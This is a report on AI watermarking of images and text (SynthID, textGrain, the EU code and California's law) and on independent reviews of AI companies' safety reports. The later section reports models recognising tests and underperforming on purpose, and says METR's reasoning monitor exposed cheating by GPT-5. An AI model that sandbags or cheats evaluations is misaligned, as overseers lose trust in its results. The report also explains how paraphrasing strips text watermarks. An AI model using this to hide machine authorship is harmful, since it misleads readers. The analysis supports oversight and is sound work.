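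Few people check for watermarks. Google reported more than 100 billion marked images and videos in May 2026. *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026) gives the October figure as more than 180 billion. The total grew by roughly 570 million a day, while people make about a million checks a day across Google's services, according to Voss (2026) in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*. Browsers and social platforms would have to check automatically for most viewers to benefit. Gowal and colleagues expect automatic checking on that scale, so they consider a fast decoder more important than a fast encoder.

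### The cost of a public detector

If a company keeps its detector private, outsiders have to trust its claim that it marks its output. A public detector lets them test the claim, but people trying to defeat the watermark can also use it to check whether they have succeeded. Determined people can remove a watermark of this kind, and Gowal and colleagues concede that perfect security is impossible. Google aims to make attacks difficult and expensive, partly by controlling access to its systems.

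Google therefore opened its detector gradually. It first gave access only to selected testers, then let Gemini users check Google's images, and in October 2026 opened the multi-company portal with daily limits and a ban on automated bulk checks. It keeps the image decoder private. If Google released the decoder, researchers could measure its error rates without asking permission, but attackers would have much more information to exploit.

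The portal's limits also hinder honest testers. Uploading the roughly 300 images needed to check a company's marking is tedious by hand but possible over several days. Showing with 95% confidence that the detector's false positive rate is below 0.1% requires testing about 3,000 unmarked photographs with no false alarms. Rijo reports that, according to the portal's FAQ, false alarms occur "in very rare cases", but neither the FAQ nor the portal's other documents include error rates, so the public can't tell how rare they are.

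OpenAI's software access is more useful for an audit because a tester can automate the checks, though only for OpenAI's content. Google could offer vetted researchers similar access and require them to publish the error rates they find. This would be a modest step, since Google already gave journalists and researchers early access to the Detector. An attacker could pose as a researcher, but Google could cut off a small group of known users much more easily than the whole public.

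Cryptography may eventually ease the problem. Gowal and colleagues want the watermark to hold longer messages, partly so that it can include a digital signature. As with a C2PA record, anyone could then confirm who signed the message without getting the secret needed to forge a signature. Outsiders would no longer have to rely on the detector's owner to tell them who made a picture, though people could still remove the watermark.

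People who use the tools also give up some privacy. According to Rijo, the SynthID Detector deletes uploads once it returns a result but keeps a "media signature" of each file for 24 hours. Even with this short retention period, a reporter with a confidential photograph has to send it to Google to find out whether OpenAI made it.

### Dependence on a competitor

Unlike the C2PA standard, SynthID's image and audio watermarks belong to one company, Google. When Google supplies watermarking to other companies as a service, those companies need access to the encoder and possibly to some of the secrets behind the hidden message. Google and OpenAI didn't say in their May announcements who runs the encoder for OpenAI's images, who holds those secrets or what OpenAI pays.

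A partner would find it hard to leave SynthID completely, because even if it used a different watermark for new images, the old ones would still need a SynthID decoder. Gowal and colleagues point out that Google can update a decoder at any time but can't change watermarks already in circulation, so detectors have to support old versions for years. If Google stopped supporting an old version, or fell out with a partner, people could lose the ability to check millions of existing images.

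A weakness in SynthID could also affect several companies at once, whereas separate watermarks force an attacker to start again for each company. But Google has more resources to fix a flaw than a small developer, and one well-maintained system may be safer than five neglected ones. The danger is greater if Google finds the flaw first, because it has a commercial reason not to disclose it and no outsider has comparable access to the system.

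The partners can run their own tests, as ElevenLabs did before it adopted SynthID. OpenAI could publish the error rates for its images and its verification page without revealing how the watermark works. Those rates would be better evidence than Google's figures alone, though OpenAI also benefits if people trust the watermark. Results from an independent laboratory with permission to run large tests would be better still.

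Many developers remain outside the arrangement, including Meta, xAI and Midjourney, which aren't on the Detector's list of supported companies. Meta and Microsoft have released their own watermarking models, which any developer can use without depending on Google. But each additional watermark gives journalists another detector to try, unless someone builds a tool that detects them all.

The biggest gap is open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia* notes that many publicly available and open models still add no watermark. SynthID is poorly suited to them because its encoder is a separate step after generation, which anyone who controls the software can leave out. A watermark built into the model can be harder to avoid, but Google rejected that approach because every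 model might then need its own detector. A company that wants to hide the origin of its images can also choose not to sign up, and the Detector's front page warns that it is "not a general AI detector".

### Why the companies agreed

Google announced the new partners less than eleven weeks before the EU's marking duty was due to take effect. Fletcher mentions the growing number of places that require machine-readable marks and presents SynthID as part of ElevenLabs' compliance tools. This is the clearest evidence that the law mattered to at least one partner.

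In its May announcement, OpenAI presents SynthID as a backup for metadata that gets lost and doesn't mention the EU or a legal duty. That is a sound technical reason, but OpenAI had known for years that metadata gets lost. The approaching law doesn't explain everything either. Nvidia joined in early 2025, well over a year before the duty began, and a legal duty to mark images doesn't require a company to use a rival's watermark.

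Using Google's system probably saved the partners time and money. Google had been running it since 2023 and had already marked billions of pictures, while a new watermark would have needed years of testing and its own detector. Google benefited too, because each new partner makes its detector more useful and gives the company more influence over what regulators consider normal practice. When Google signed the EU's marking code in July, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) listed the company's SynthID partners and warned against adding "more regulatory complexity" while the technology was still developing.

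An invisible watermark in an image also drives away few customers, and OpenAI announced its image watermark with no geographical limit. When it extended its marking to text in October 2026, however, it did so only in the EU, citing the AI Act.

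## The EU marking code and the arrival of text watermarks, 2026

OpenAI could have marked its text years before the EU required it to. On 4 August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had a reliable way to detect ChatGPT's writing. One person told the newspaper, "It's just a matter of pressing a button." The project had been ready for about a year, and staff had argued over it for roughly two, according to the passage quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*.

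Money was one reason nobody pressed it. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* noted that some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it included watermarks. According to the Journal, nearly 30% said this when OpenAI asked in April 2023 how they would react if it watermarked its text and a rival didn't. As in the prisoner's dilemma from 2023, a company that marks its output alone loses customers to one that doesn't.

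OpenAI gave other reasons in an update to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), posted the same day as the Journal's article. The company said it had put images and audio first because people generally considered them riskier. Its text watermark survived light paraphrasing, but anyone could remove it by running the text through a translator or another AI model. OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. These were fair points, and they still applied when OpenAI released a text watermark in October 2026, but by then the law required one.

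### What the code requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act covers text as well as images, audio and video. Marking and detection must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for cost and the state of the art. AI that only helps with standard editing is exempt. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the requirements from 2 August to 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) points out that these systems included most of the chatbots and image generators people had used that summer.

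The code of practice that the European Commission published on 10 June 2026 turns the duty into specific measures. It generally requires two layers of marking, but makes an exception for plain text, which can't carry metadata:

| Content | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Yes | Yes |
| Text in a file such as a PDF or Word document | Yes | Yes |
| Plain text of more than 200 tokens | No | Yes |
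| Very short plain text | No | No |

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that language models read and write. The 200-token threshold is about 150 English words, so a long email needs a watermark but a one-line reply doesn't. Copying text out of a Word document leaves the metadata behind, so only the watermark can stay with the text.

Signatories also have to provide a free detector for every kind of mark they use. The detector is normally open to the general public if they may see the content. But companies may restrict access to detectors for plain text, because these are less reliable and can mislead people. They must still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups. The restriction is supposed to end once better detectors become the state of the art, but the code doesn't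 set a date.

Signatories must also give journalists, researchers and the other expert groups free access to their detectors with no limit on the number of requests, which would make large audits much easier. Google's public SynthID Detector has limits, so the company needs to offer these groups another route. OpenAI's checking service for images and audio also has strict limits. OpenAI's *Content provenance* tells organisations to apply for higher ones, which the company grants case by case. A researcher who needs 3,000 checks to measure a false positive rate can now cite the code in that application.

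Two less prominent rules are also useful. One lets users download a detection result as a signed file that identifies the content and the time of the check, so a newsroom can later prove what the detector reported. The other requires a signatory that retires a detector to replace it with one that still reads the old marks. If the company shuts down, it must hand its detector to the authorities. This reduces the risk that millions of marked files can no longer be checked because a supplier has stopped supporting its detector.

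The code is much weaker on how well the marks must work. Companies measure their own error rates on content of different lengths and subjects. They also test whether the marks survive ordinary changes, which for text include swapping words, paraphrasing, and translating a passage into another language and back. The code sets no minimum score for these tests, and companies only have to achieve what is technically feasible. Authorities can review the test records and get access to the marking and detection tools. Bringing in independent experts is optional, and signatories don't have to publish their error rates.

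### Who signed

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 had signed the section for companies that generate content or supply the marking technology, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The rest had signed only the section on visible labels, which is for organisations that use AI to make or publish content. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code for general-purpose models a year earlier.

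Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Midjourney and xAI had not signed the code. They may still mark their output. ElevenLabs already uses SynthID, and Article 50 applies to all five if they offer their generators in the EU. But they haven't promised to give researchers free, unlimited use of a detector, and the Act requires only that the output be detectable.

The total of 103 is also a poor measure of how much AI text the code covers, because many signatories are small firms in fields such as recruitment and translation, while a handful of developers produce most of the AI text that people read. The absence of one company the size of xAI matters more than the participation of dozens of small firms.

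### Counting favoured words

An image watermark can make tiny changes to millions of pixels. Text has far fewer places to hide a signal, because changing a word can change the meaning. Companies therefore put the signal into word choices that hardly affect the meaning, such as whether to call the weather "grey" or "overcast".

*A Watermark for Large Language Models*, by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, describes the simplest method to understand. A language model writes one token at a time by assigning a probability to each possible next token and then picking one at random. Before each pick, the watermarking software uses a secret key and the preceding token to select part of the vocabulary, say half of it, as a "green list", and makes those tokens slightly more likely. The list changes at every step so that readers don't see the same words over and over.

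Someone who writes without the key will use green tokens about half the time by accident. The detector, which has the key, recreates the lists and counts how many tokens in the passage are green. If *G* of the *T* tokens are green, it calculates:

$$z=\frac{G-T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

The numerator is the number of green tokens above the average expected by chance, and the denominator is the usual size of chance variation. In a 200-token passage with 60% green tokens, *G* is 120, which is 20 more than expected. Chance variation is about 7, so *z* is 2.8. In a 400-token passage with the same percentage, the excess is 40 and chance variation is 10, so *z* is 4.0. About one in 400 unmarked passages would reach 2.8, and about one in 30,000 would reach 4.0.

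Length therefore makes a big difference. The company also has to decide how high *z* must be before the detector reports a watermark. If each token in marked text has a 60% chance of being green, the detector would find these shares of marked passages:

| False positive rate | Found at 200 tokens | Found at 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 36% | 81% |
| 0.01% | 17% | 60% |

A teacher who wants almost no false accusations would have to accept that the detector misses most short essays. A stronger watermark, with perhaps 70% green tokens, would catch more of them but interfere more with the model's choice of words.

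### How SynthID-Text and textGrain differ

The green list pushes the model towards some words and away from others. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed another approach in 2022 that leaves the probabilities unchanged. A model uses random numbers to choose among likely words, and in Aaronson's method the software generates those numbers from a secret key and the previous few words. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can regenerate the numbers and check whether the words match them.

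SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, does this with a tournament. The software draws candidate tokens using the model's probabilities, so a likely token can enter several times. It pairs them up, and scores generated from the key determine which token wins each match. Winners advance until one token is left. To check a passage, the detector recalculates the scores of its tokens, which tend to be higher in marked text.

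A single match shows why this doesn't favour any word in the long run. Suppose the model is equally likely to write "grey" or "overcast", and the software draws two candidates. If the key scores "grey" higher, "grey" loses only when both candidates are "overcast", so it wins 75% of the time. When the key scores "overcast" higher, "grey" wins 25% of the time. The key is equally likely to favour either word, so "grey" still wins 50% of the time on average.

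The same calculation explains why facts are hard to mark. If the model gives one word a 99% chance, an alternative with a 1% chance rises only to about 2% even when the key favours it. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, whose title has only one correct second word. Arithmetic and most computer code leave little room for a watermark for the same reason.

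Methods like Aaronson's have a different drawback. With the same key and the same preceding words, the software may pick the same next word every time, so a user who asks for a second version gets one too similar to the first. OpenAI's textGrain deals with this by keeping part of the choice random. In *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (Fan, 2026), Li Xiang, first author of OpenAI's technical report, gave China Science Daily a simplified example of a sentence about the weather that could end in "warm" or "cold". Without a watermark, each word has a 50% chance. With one, half of the possible keys raise "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average across all keys is still 50%.

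OpenAI measures this effect in entropy, the amount of randomness left in a choice. A 50–50 choice has one bit of entropy and a 70–30 choice has about 0.88, so a watermark that shifts the odds from 50–50 to 70–30 removes about 0.12 bits. The company limits how much entropy the watermark may remove.

The extra randomness also weakens the signal, and *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) studies how best to detect the weakened signal. The detector gives each token a score that averages 1 in unmarked text and tends to be higher in marked text, then adds up the scores. An unmarked 400-token passage would total about 400, and if the scores are independent, only about 1% of such passages would exceed 448.

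### Three ways of introducing it

Google had been marking Gemini's text since 2024, well before the duty began. Anthropic announced its plans in August 2026 and OpenAI followed on 5 October:

| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | SynthID-Text | A version of SynthID-Text | textGrain |
| Text it marks | Gemini's | Claude's, worldwide | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; elsewhere, only for API customers who switch it on |
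| Main stated reason | Misinformation and misattribution | The AI Act | The AI Act |
| Who can check text | Not part of the public SynthID Detector | Eligible organisations and selected business customers | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Google also released its text watermark as open-source software. Other developers can use it to mark their own models' text and detect those marks, but they can't detect Gemini's marks without Google's key.

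Anthropic said in August that it was marking text worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region, and that it would keep looking at other approaches. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for 19 models, including many that predated the August deadline. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. A missing mark may therefore prove nothing unless the tester kept the default settings.

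In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), OpenAI described text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations". OpenAI started with the EU to give itself "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", according to Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026). OpenAI didn't name the models that API customers could watermark or explain what makes ChatGPT text eligible, so an outsider who finds unmarked ChatGPT text in France can't easily tell whether the watermark failed or was never applied.

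The regional limit fits the 2023 survey well. In the EU, OpenAI's competitors have the same duty, so a user who dislikes watermarks has fewer alternatives. In the United States, OpenAI would have been marking text while some of its rivals did not. OpenAI doesn't cite this reason, and caution about a new technology would also explain the decision. But text generated outside the EU can still reach readers there. Someone in Ohio can use ChatGPT to write a fake news article for German readers, and it won't have a watermark.

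Google's experience suggests the commercial danger is smaller than OpenAI feared. Users seem to object more to the announcement of a watermark than to a watermark they can't see. Many people were upset when Anthropic described its watermark, even though Google appeared to have been doing something similar already, as Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) points out.

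### Who can check

On 2 December, the day the marking duty began to apply to older systems, the public still couldn't check text for Anthropic's or OpenAI's watermark. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Aaronson said he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" by the lack of effective detectors for the public.

Anthropic's list of eligible organisations closely follows the code's. OpenAI mentions AI research and academic institutions and decides each application separately. OpenAI may well approve journalists as "expert organizations", but the code already entitles verified journalists to access if they have a legitimate need.

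There are good reasons to keep these detectors from the public. A false positive could get an honest student punished, and a cheat could keep editing an essay until the detector stopped finding the mark. But the restriction also means that ordinary users can't check OpenAI's promise about text, as they easily can with its promise about images.

OpenAI's watermark switch for API customers may give specialists a partial way around this. A tester could send a model the same half-finished sentence 100 times with the watermark off and 100 times with it on, then compare how often each next word appears. A shift from 50% to 70%, as in Li's example, would be large enough to show up. The test wouldn't work if OpenAI changed its key between requests, and it wouldn't measure how well the detector performs. But it could show that the switch changes the text, and the tester would need only an ordinary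 developer account.

### How often the detector is right

OpenAI published some test results, all at a target false positive rate of 1%. According to Rijo, its detector found about 80% of watermarks in 200-token passages about psychology and about 95% in 400-token passages. Detection rates were "substantially lower" for subjects that allow less choice of words, such as mathematics. OpenAI also reported that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but published no figures for that comparison.

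The most quoted figure, a 17% detection rate after a quarter of the words change, comes from a test that replaced words with synonyms in 400-token passages, according to China Science Daily. The detector found 92% of watermarks before any changes and 66% after testers replaced 10% of the words. The 80% figure came from 200-token passages, where detection would probably be even lower after the same edits.

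Editing weakens the watermark so much because the test for each word also depends on the words before it. In the green-list test, replacing one word changes the list for the next. If someone replaces a quarter of the words at random, only about 56% of the words (0.75 × 0.75) are still original and follow an original word. In a 400-token passage, *z* would drop from 4.0 to about 2.25, just below the 2.33 needed for a 1% false positive rate. A method that uses several preceding words loses more of its signal. Another AI model can replace 75 words of a 300-word essay in seconds, though few people would do it by hand.

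Even for unedited text, the results depend on how common marked text is. If a university checks 1,000 essays of about 200 tokens, and 100 of them contain the watermark, OpenAI's figures imply this outcome:

| | Detector reports a watermark | Detector reports none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 marked essays | 80 | 20 |
| 900 unmarked essays | 9 | 891 |

The detector flags 89 essays, and nine of them, about one in ten, have no watermark. If only ten of the 1,000 essays were marked, it would correctly flag eight and wrongly flag about ten, so most of the flagged essays would be unmarked. A flag alone is therefore not enough evidence to punish a student. The same detector could be very useful for estimating how much of a website comes from ChatGPT, because a researcher can correct for known error rates across thousands of pages.

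The 1% false positive rate is also a target, and OpenAI warns that strong results under ideal conditions don't guarantee reliable detection in everyday use. Outside researchers with access could test the detector on thousands of texts written before ChatGPT existed, none of which can contain the mark. If it flagged 3% of them, wrong accusations in the university example would triple to 27.

A detector can also correctly identify a watermark and still mislead people about who wrote the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that Claude's mark may appear in text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread or translated. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with the law, which exempts proofreading from marking and lets articles written entirely by AI appear without a visible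 label if a person has reviewed them and taken editorial responsibility for them.

Anthropic answered the proofreading complaint the next day, saying that the watermark affects only words Claude chooses, so a few corrected commas usually leave too little to detect. That should hold for light corrections, but a translation consists entirely of Claude's words, and a detector can't distinguish a novelist's translated chapter from one Claude made up. OpenAI had earlier raised a similar worry about second-language writers, who are more likely to need heavy editing or translation.

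### Does a watermark make the writing worse?

After Anthropic's announcement, critics argued that anything that influences a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. She said the drafters had discussed the length cut-off with major providers before setting it at 200 tokens. Her fellow co-chair Dino Pedreschi agreed, and a Commission spokesperson also rejected the complaint, according to Uuk.

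All three had a stake in the code, so test results are more persuasive. Google DeepMind marked some of Gemini's responses, compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for unmarked ones, and found no statistically significant difference. In a separate study, people who read marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Anthropic reports no effect in its own tests, and OpenAI found no meaningful drop in its Astra model's benchmark scores. The companies ran these tests themselves, but Google published its results in a scientific journal two years before the duty began, when it could still have dropped a watermark that annoyed its users.

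The critics are right that a watermark can make repeated answers more alike even if average ratings stay the same, which matters to someone who asks for 20 different slogans. OpenAI evidently takes this problem seriously, since it designed textGrain partly to limit it. Ratings of single answers can't measure this effect, so a fair test would compare sets of answers to the same question, with and without the watermark.

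### Finding the right detector

Someone who suspects that a paragraph is AI-generated has to know whose watermark to look for. *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem* (Hof, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which 100 companies offer the same open model, each with its own watermark key. A reader would have to try 100 detectors, and each result would apply to only one company.

For text, running all 100 detectors would also produce many false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts and their errors are independent, at least one will flag a given unmarked text about 63% of the time. Lowering each detector's rate to 0.01% would bring the combined rate back to about 1%, but in the green-list example it would also cut the detection rate at 200 tokens from 69% to 17%.

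The marking code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can choose one or more of these options:

- a standard way for one tool to send a file or text to the right companies' detectors and interpret the answers
- a "signpost" in the content that anyone can read and that names the detector to use
- a shared detector run by a group of signatories, which any other signatory can join
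- another solution that works about as well.

A signpost would solve the false alarm problem because the reader would need only one detector. It could easily go in the metadata of an image or a PDF. Plain text is much harder, because the signpost would itself have to be a watermark, and a publicly readable mark is easier to remove or forge. A shared detector would be simpler for users, but it would need a way to control the combined error rate, and somebody would have to run it and decide who gets access. The code bars signatories from excluding one another, so Google couldn't reserve a shared detector for its SynthID partners.

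None of the options requires companies to open their text detectors to the public. By February, a fact-checker may be able to check text for several companies' watermarks in one place, while an ordinary reader still can't check for any.

### California's law and the complaint about overlap

California has its own marking law, the AI Transparency Act (SB 942), which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024. It applies to generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users. Providers must offer a free public detector, embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and let users add a visible label. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a new one.

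The act was originally due to take effect on 1 January 2026. An amendment in October 2025, AB 853, moved the start to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's duty, and added later dates for other companies:

| From | Who | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Large AI providers | Mark images, video and audio, and offer a free detector |
| 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms | Show users the provenance data in a file and avoid knowingly stripping it |
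| 1 January 2027 | Sites that host AI models for download | Stop knowingly offering generators that don't add the hidden disclosure |
| 1 January 2028 | Camera and phone makers | Let users embed provenance data in what they record |

California's law doesn't require marks in text, so it gives OpenAI no reason to extend textGrain to American users. But it requires more than the EU code does for images. The hidden disclosure must include the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as technically feasible and reasonable. The EU code only encourages companies to record most of these details.

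Complying with both the EU and California laws looks manageable, although Google warned about regulatory complexity when it signed the EU code. A Content Credential with all the details California requires can also serve as the signed metadata layer in Europe, and one public detector can serve users in both places. Google's argument is stronger for watermarks, which have no common standard yet. A company that builds its own watermark for February 2027 might have to replace it once standards bodies agree on a different one.

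California's platform rule also addresses the loss of provenance metadata on social media. The EU code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve this metadata. From January 2027, a large platform in California that knowingly strips it will break the law. Anyone with an account can upload a marked picture to test whether the metadata survives.

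## Outside checks of company safety reports, 2025 to 2026

Outsiders can't check a safety report the way they can check a picture for a watermark, because most of the evidence behind the report stays inside the company. This includes unreleased models' test scores, staff surveys and records of computing power. Researchers who score public documents can spot what is missing, and the new laws make companies write more of these documents. But the scoring and the laws do little to reveal bad measurements or misleading descriptions, which an outsider needs access to the company's evidence to find.

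### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs access to the model, preferably a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. But testing the model alone can give misleading results, because it may recognise a test and deliberately do badly. When the non-profit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI to read the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it also exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" gave METR more confidence in the results, but that part of the check still depended on OpenAI's honesty.

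A risk report also covers things that testing a model can't reveal, such as how much AI speeds up the company's research. To check these, a reviewer needs internal data, staff who can explain it, and enough time to notice when the explanations don't match the data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should know how tests go wrong, own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially.

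The last requirement is freedom to publish. Under METR's agreement with Anthropic, Anthropic can redact any non-public information, but METR can disclose that it has done so and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material. Readers then know roughly where information is missing, which they often can't tell from a company's own report.

### METR's early reviews

METR began by reviewing Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what was redacted from the public version. METR acknowledged that its methods in this review would not have worked against a developer trying to game them. METR (2026) also used an unredacted text when it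 reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March.

The review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was more critical. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and that its answer options were too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

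METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the report alone. It came to agree after running its own tests of Opus 4.6 and seeing no public sign that the model had automated a whole field. An outsider without special access could have criticised the survey's design, but would have had trouble finding the miscounted answer.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster research. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects. It did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

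### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, highlights the company's admission that it had missed a gap in its chemical and biological safeguards for eleven months. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated the company's public statement that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

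METR had also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

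Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. Since 1.97 is less than 2, the public sentence was defensible, but it left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the figure was so close to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

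METR published that review on 5 November, almost twelve weeks after the risk report. The same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said in its amended securities filing that it had met it. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's review may have had some influence, but Anthropic was already moving towards the same position.

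### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Alongside the review, METR published a much larger investigation of its own. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 12 August to 29 October studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and holding about fifteen interviews. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but gave it free use of its models.

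METR worked only from records and interviews. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests for information. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so it could report only that Anthropic had dropped the check.

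The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable calculations gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Based on all the evidence they had seen, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

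METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. If the pace doubled, Anthropic would have been at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

### What a reader can check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The reader's position varies a lot from one finding to the next:

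| METR's finding | What a reader can examine | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast | The trend in scores and how the result changes with different assumptions | Scores of unreleased models, which come from Anthropic |
| Overall progress is about twice as fast | The benchmark evidence | Redacted measures, including estimates of progress in algorithms |
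| AI causes most of the acceleration | Some remarks and informal estimates from staff | Most of METR's reasons |
| Progress could accelerate further | METR's general conclusions | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

Unreleased models matter a good deal even in the first row. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate. The internal scores make a lasting change in that rate look more likely, but no outsider can rerun those tests.

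In an informal poll, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. As a different kind of check, Ajeya Cotra (2026) asked in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* whether that estimate could be consistent with only a doubling of overall progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted text.

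Progress depends on both computing power and better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, algorithmic progress speeds up by the square root of that amount, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

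The agreement between the two figures, ten and twelve, is weak evidence because Cotra calls hers very uncertain and the poll counted emoji reactions on Slack. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people haven't necessarily become better at estimating their effect.

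### The case for redacting

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This argument is about safety as well as commerce, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing the details of how one company achieved it could make the danger worse. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

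Anthropic would make the same redactions whether it was protecting the public from a faster AI race or protecting itself from competitors, so a reader can't tell which consideration decided a particular case. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter dated 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White called the material "highly commercially sensitive", accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and described this as a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

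In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason for not publishing something is not a reason for keeping it from a committee that can read it in private. He is right that Anthropic's stated reason doesn't cover his second request. The company could still worry about leaks, but it has already shown the material to METR. Mowshowitz similarly wants the US Congress to see the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

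Outside reports can be published with less redaction than this. Earlier in the year, METR assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The subject probably explains much of the difference, because a rival learns more from a list of successful research shortcuts than from a description of how a company supervises its agents.

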